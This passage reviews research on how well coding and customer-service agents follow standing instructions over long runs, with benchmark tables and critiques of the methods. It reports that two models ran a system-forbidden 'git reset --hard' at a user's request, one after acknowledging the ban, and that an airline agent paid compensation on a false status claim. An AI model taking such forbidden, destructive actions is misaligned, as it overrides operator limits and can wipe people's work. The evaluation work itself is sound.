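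Each task has an average of 33 yes-or-no checks. To write them, Ding and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.1 on each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then proposed checks from the records of these runs and merged them into one list, which people reviewed with help from a model. In a separate audit, over 95% of the sampled checks were clear and grounded in the instructions.

Three judging models assess the record of the whole run, including tool calls and, where available, the agent's reasoning. They skip a conditional rule if its condition never came up. Because each check gets one verdict for the entire run, the scores don't show whether an agent broke a rule at step 5 or step 50.

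The table shows the average over the three judges. "Single checks" is the average share of checks passed per task, and "whole tasks" refers to tasks in which the agent passed every check.

| Model | Single checks | Whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 12.7% |
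| MiniMax-M2 | 80.3% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 13.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% |

Passing 33 checks is much harder than passing one, so a gap this large between the columns doesn't require a long run. Ding and colleagues, however, interpret the gap as a sign that agents are fragile over long runs. If Claude Opus 4.5 passed each check independently 85.6% of the time, it would pass all 33 in only 0.6% of tasks. It did so in 28.1%, so its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks.

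Whole-task scores can differ even when the share of checks passed is the same, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 80.9% of checks in both Claude Code and Kilo, but it passed 16.7% of whole tasks in Claude Code and 4.4% in Kilo.

Some of these failures are mistakes in the coding work rather than broken rules. Ding and colleagues classify 79% of the checks as compliance with formats, styles and policies. Most of the others assess whether the agent wrote the required code, explained existing code correctly or ran the right tests. An agent that follows every rule but writes a faulty function would therefore fail the whole task. Reporting the compliance checks separately would measure adherence more clearly.

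The whole-task score generally fell as the number of steps rose, except with Claude Opus 4.5. This could reflect decay, but longer runs also trigger more of the conditional checks and give an agent more opportunities to break a rule. Harder tasks probably take more steps too. Comparing short and long runs of the same task would control for difficulty, but a run may be long because the agent made an early mistake and spent many steps repairing it.

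An agent can also break a rule because it gives another instruction priority. Ding and colleagues tested this with 32 further tasks, each with one deliberate conflict. In one scenario, the system message forbids the command `git reset --hard`, which can discard a programmer's work, and the user asks the agent to run it. Six of the eight models never ran the command. Doubao-Seed-1.8 ran it in 75% of cases and ChatGLM-4.6 ran it every time, although the small number of tasks makes these percentages uncertain. In a published example, Doubao-Seed-1.8 acknowledged the prohibition before running the command, so it hadn't forgotten the rule.

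Ding and colleagues also let four models retry tasks in which they had failed some checks, with the failed checks added to the user's request. The share of whole tasks passed rose from 21–38% to 35–46%. Some of that gain might have come from just trying again. But most of the second attempts still failed at least one check, even though the request now included the checks the model had failed, so losing track of the instructions can't be the whole reason for the failures.

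### A follow rate beside the pass rate

Scoring the task and the rules separately makes it clearer what went wrong. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company does this when training its coding models. Poolside starts with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs, and adds generated requirements to the system message, such as limits on which tools the agent may use. The project's tests determine the pass rate. To measure the follow rate, a judging model splits the system message into independent requirements and checks each one against the record of the run. Poolside compared the judge with human annotations and measured how well several judging models agreed.

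Separate rates for task completion and rule-following still don't show how often an agent does both. Suppose the shop's assistant completes the task in 70 of 100 runs and follows every rule in 60. It could do both in anywhere from 30 to 60 runs. If it does both in 60, only 10 of the 70 successful runs involve a violation. If it does both in 30, 40 of them do, but the pass rate is 70% in either case. A benchmark should therefore also report the share of runs that succeed without a violation.

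The pass rate and follow rate can improve together. Poolside raised both by trying different ways of adding rules to the training examples. Without such examples, the models broke the system message's rules in over half of the agent tasks used for reinforcement learning, and received no reward for those tasks.

Poolside describes this as catastrophic forgetting, which means that further training has weakened something the model previously learned. Such forgetting affects the model from the first step of a run. Decay within a run would appear only as a difference between early and late steps, which a single follow rate for the whole run cannot show.

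### More steps or more text

If adherence falls during a run, the number of steps and the length of the text are both possible causes, and they usually grow together. Mittal tried to separate their effects on task success, but not on adherence.

Three of Mittal's four synthetic tasks give the model a series of operations: updating account balances, tracking a variable through reassignments, or editing a short string. The model receives the same operations in three formats. In the natural format, it gets one operation per turn and keeps the full history. In the compressed format, it also gets one per turn, but keeps only recent messages and a carried-over record of the current state. In the padded format, it gets all the operations in a single message.

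With each doubling in the number of operations, the odds of success fell by 36% in the natural format, 50% in the compressed format and 33% in the padded format. A model that succeeded 80% of the time with two operations would succeed about 41%, 20% and 45% of the time, respectively, with 32 operations. Actual starting success rates differed between formats, and success was highest in the natural format at every length.

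Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The main evidence is the compressed format, where shortening the context made the decline steeper. But the compression also removed part of the model's earlier work, which the model may have needed. In the other two formats, each additional operation also adds text, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A cleaner test would keep the number of operations constant and add irrelevant text between them. The results suggest that cutting the history is risky, whatever the cause of the decline.

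Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This drop doesn't show that failure becomes more likely as a run goes on, as Mittal concludes, because the averages include runs that had already gone wrong. An agent that gets an account balance wrong at step 5 will probably still have the wrong balance at step 20, even if it handles every later operation correctly. Measuring whether the risk increases requires looking only at runs with no earlier mistake, as h_n does for SysBench.

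Mittal found that in 21% of runs, the agent wrote at least one response that the software could not read as a valid action. This is a failure of adherence, because the required response format is a standing instruction that applies at every step. Such failures were more common in longer runs, but this would happen even if the risk per step never changed. Error rates at each step would show whether agents get worse at following the format as a run goes on.

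### Finding facts in a long record

Agents may also fail because they can't find or combine information from earlier in the run. AgentLongBench, by Fang and colleagues, tests this with questions about records of a puzzle game. A rule-based program generates the records, so the tested model doesn't choose any of the actions in them.

Fang and colleagues measured how much text a model must go through to gather the evidence for an answer. They compared GPT-4.1's accuracy on four groups of questions, all with 128,000-token records. Some questions concern the game's feedback, and others concern the tool results, which are either short or long.

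| Tool results | Question concerns | Text needed to gather the evidence, in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Game feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Short | Game feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Short | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Long | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy was lower when the answer depended on more of the text, even though the total length was the same. The questions also differ in other ways, such as whether the model must count or compare entries, so the amount of relevant text may not explain the whole difference.

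A standing instruction is often just one sentence, so the shop's rule about prices should be much easier to find than evidence scattered over thousands of tokens. A model could therefore do badly on AgentLongBench and still follow the rule.

Adding a memory system helped little. Fang and colleagues tested four systems that store parts of the record and retrieve them when needed, all with the same Qwen3-30B model. At most lengths, the model did better with the record itself. One likely reason is that solving the puzzle requires all the earlier clues, and the systems retrieved only some of them. Remembering standing instructions is easier, since a memory system may only need to keep a short list.

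### Reminders during a run

If agents fail because old information no longer influences them, repeating that information at the right moment should help. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a second model watch the agent. After each step, this memory agent reads the task description, the eight most recent messages and its own notes. It updates the notes, then either sends the agent a short reminder or does nothing. Reminders can cover requirements, facts about the environment, failed attempts, earlier diagnoses and unfinished parts of the task.

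Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent on two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks. In τ²-Bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company and must follow the company's policies.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Tasks passed without reminders | Tasks passed with reminders | Additional tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
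| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2 |
| τ²-Bench, 278 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 19 |
| τ²-Bench, 278 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 7 |

All four scores rose, but the gains are small compared with chance variation. For Sonnet 4.5, the standard error on the difference is about 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 4 points on τ²-Bench if the runs are independent. Using the same tasks in both conditions probably reduces the error somewhat. Repeating each task several times would give a more reliable result.

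Sonnet 4.5 may also have benefited from a stronger model's judgement, rather than from being reminded of something it had lost. The gains shrank to about 2.5 points when Opus 4.6 played both roles, which fits that explanation, although a stronger agent may also need fewer reminders.

Wu and colleagues tried several variations on τ²-Bench with Sonnet 4.5 as the agent.

| Variation | Tasks passed |
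|---|---|
| No reminders | 55.0% |
| Notes, with reminders only when the memory agent considers them useful | 61.2% |
| Notes, with a reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| All notes shown to the agent at every step, with no reminders | 58.6% |
| Reminders without lasting notes | 60.8% |
| Mem0, a general memory system | 60.8% |

The version without lasting notes gained almost as much as the full system, although it kept no record of earlier events in the run. The memory agent still had the task description, so it could repeat an original requirement, but it couldn't restore any other fact that had dropped out of the recent messages. On average, then, much of the benefit seems to come from a second look at the task and the latest steps. The lasting notes may matter more in some settings. Sonnet 4.5 passed 78% of the airline tasks with the full system, 62% without the notes, and 68% with no reminders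 at all. But there are only 50 airline tasks, so these differences are uncertain too.

Wu and colleagues describe examples of agents both breaking rules and losing track of facts. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, although the agent had already looked up the account and found an ordinary membership. Without reminders, the agent paid compensation based on the claim, but with reminders it relied on the record. In another conversation, a reminder about the policy on basic-economy tickets stopped the agent from making a flight change that the policy prohibited. On Terminal-Bench, reminders were often about commands that had already failed, which has little to do with adherence.

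The scores count only completed tasks, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better adherence. A direct test would limit the reminders to standing instructions and count violations with and without the reminders. It would also record whether each instruction was still in the agent's context. If reminders reduced violations of instructions still in context, the agent had been failing to apply instructions it could access.

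Reminders can also distract an agent. Wu and colleagues found that the memory agent sometimes presented guesses too confidently or raised concerns that led to unnecessary checks. In a separate experiment on terminal tasks, they used the smaller Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent. Its reminders lowered the average score from 0.709 to 0.693 before it was trained on when and how to intervene, and raised it to 0.734 afterward.
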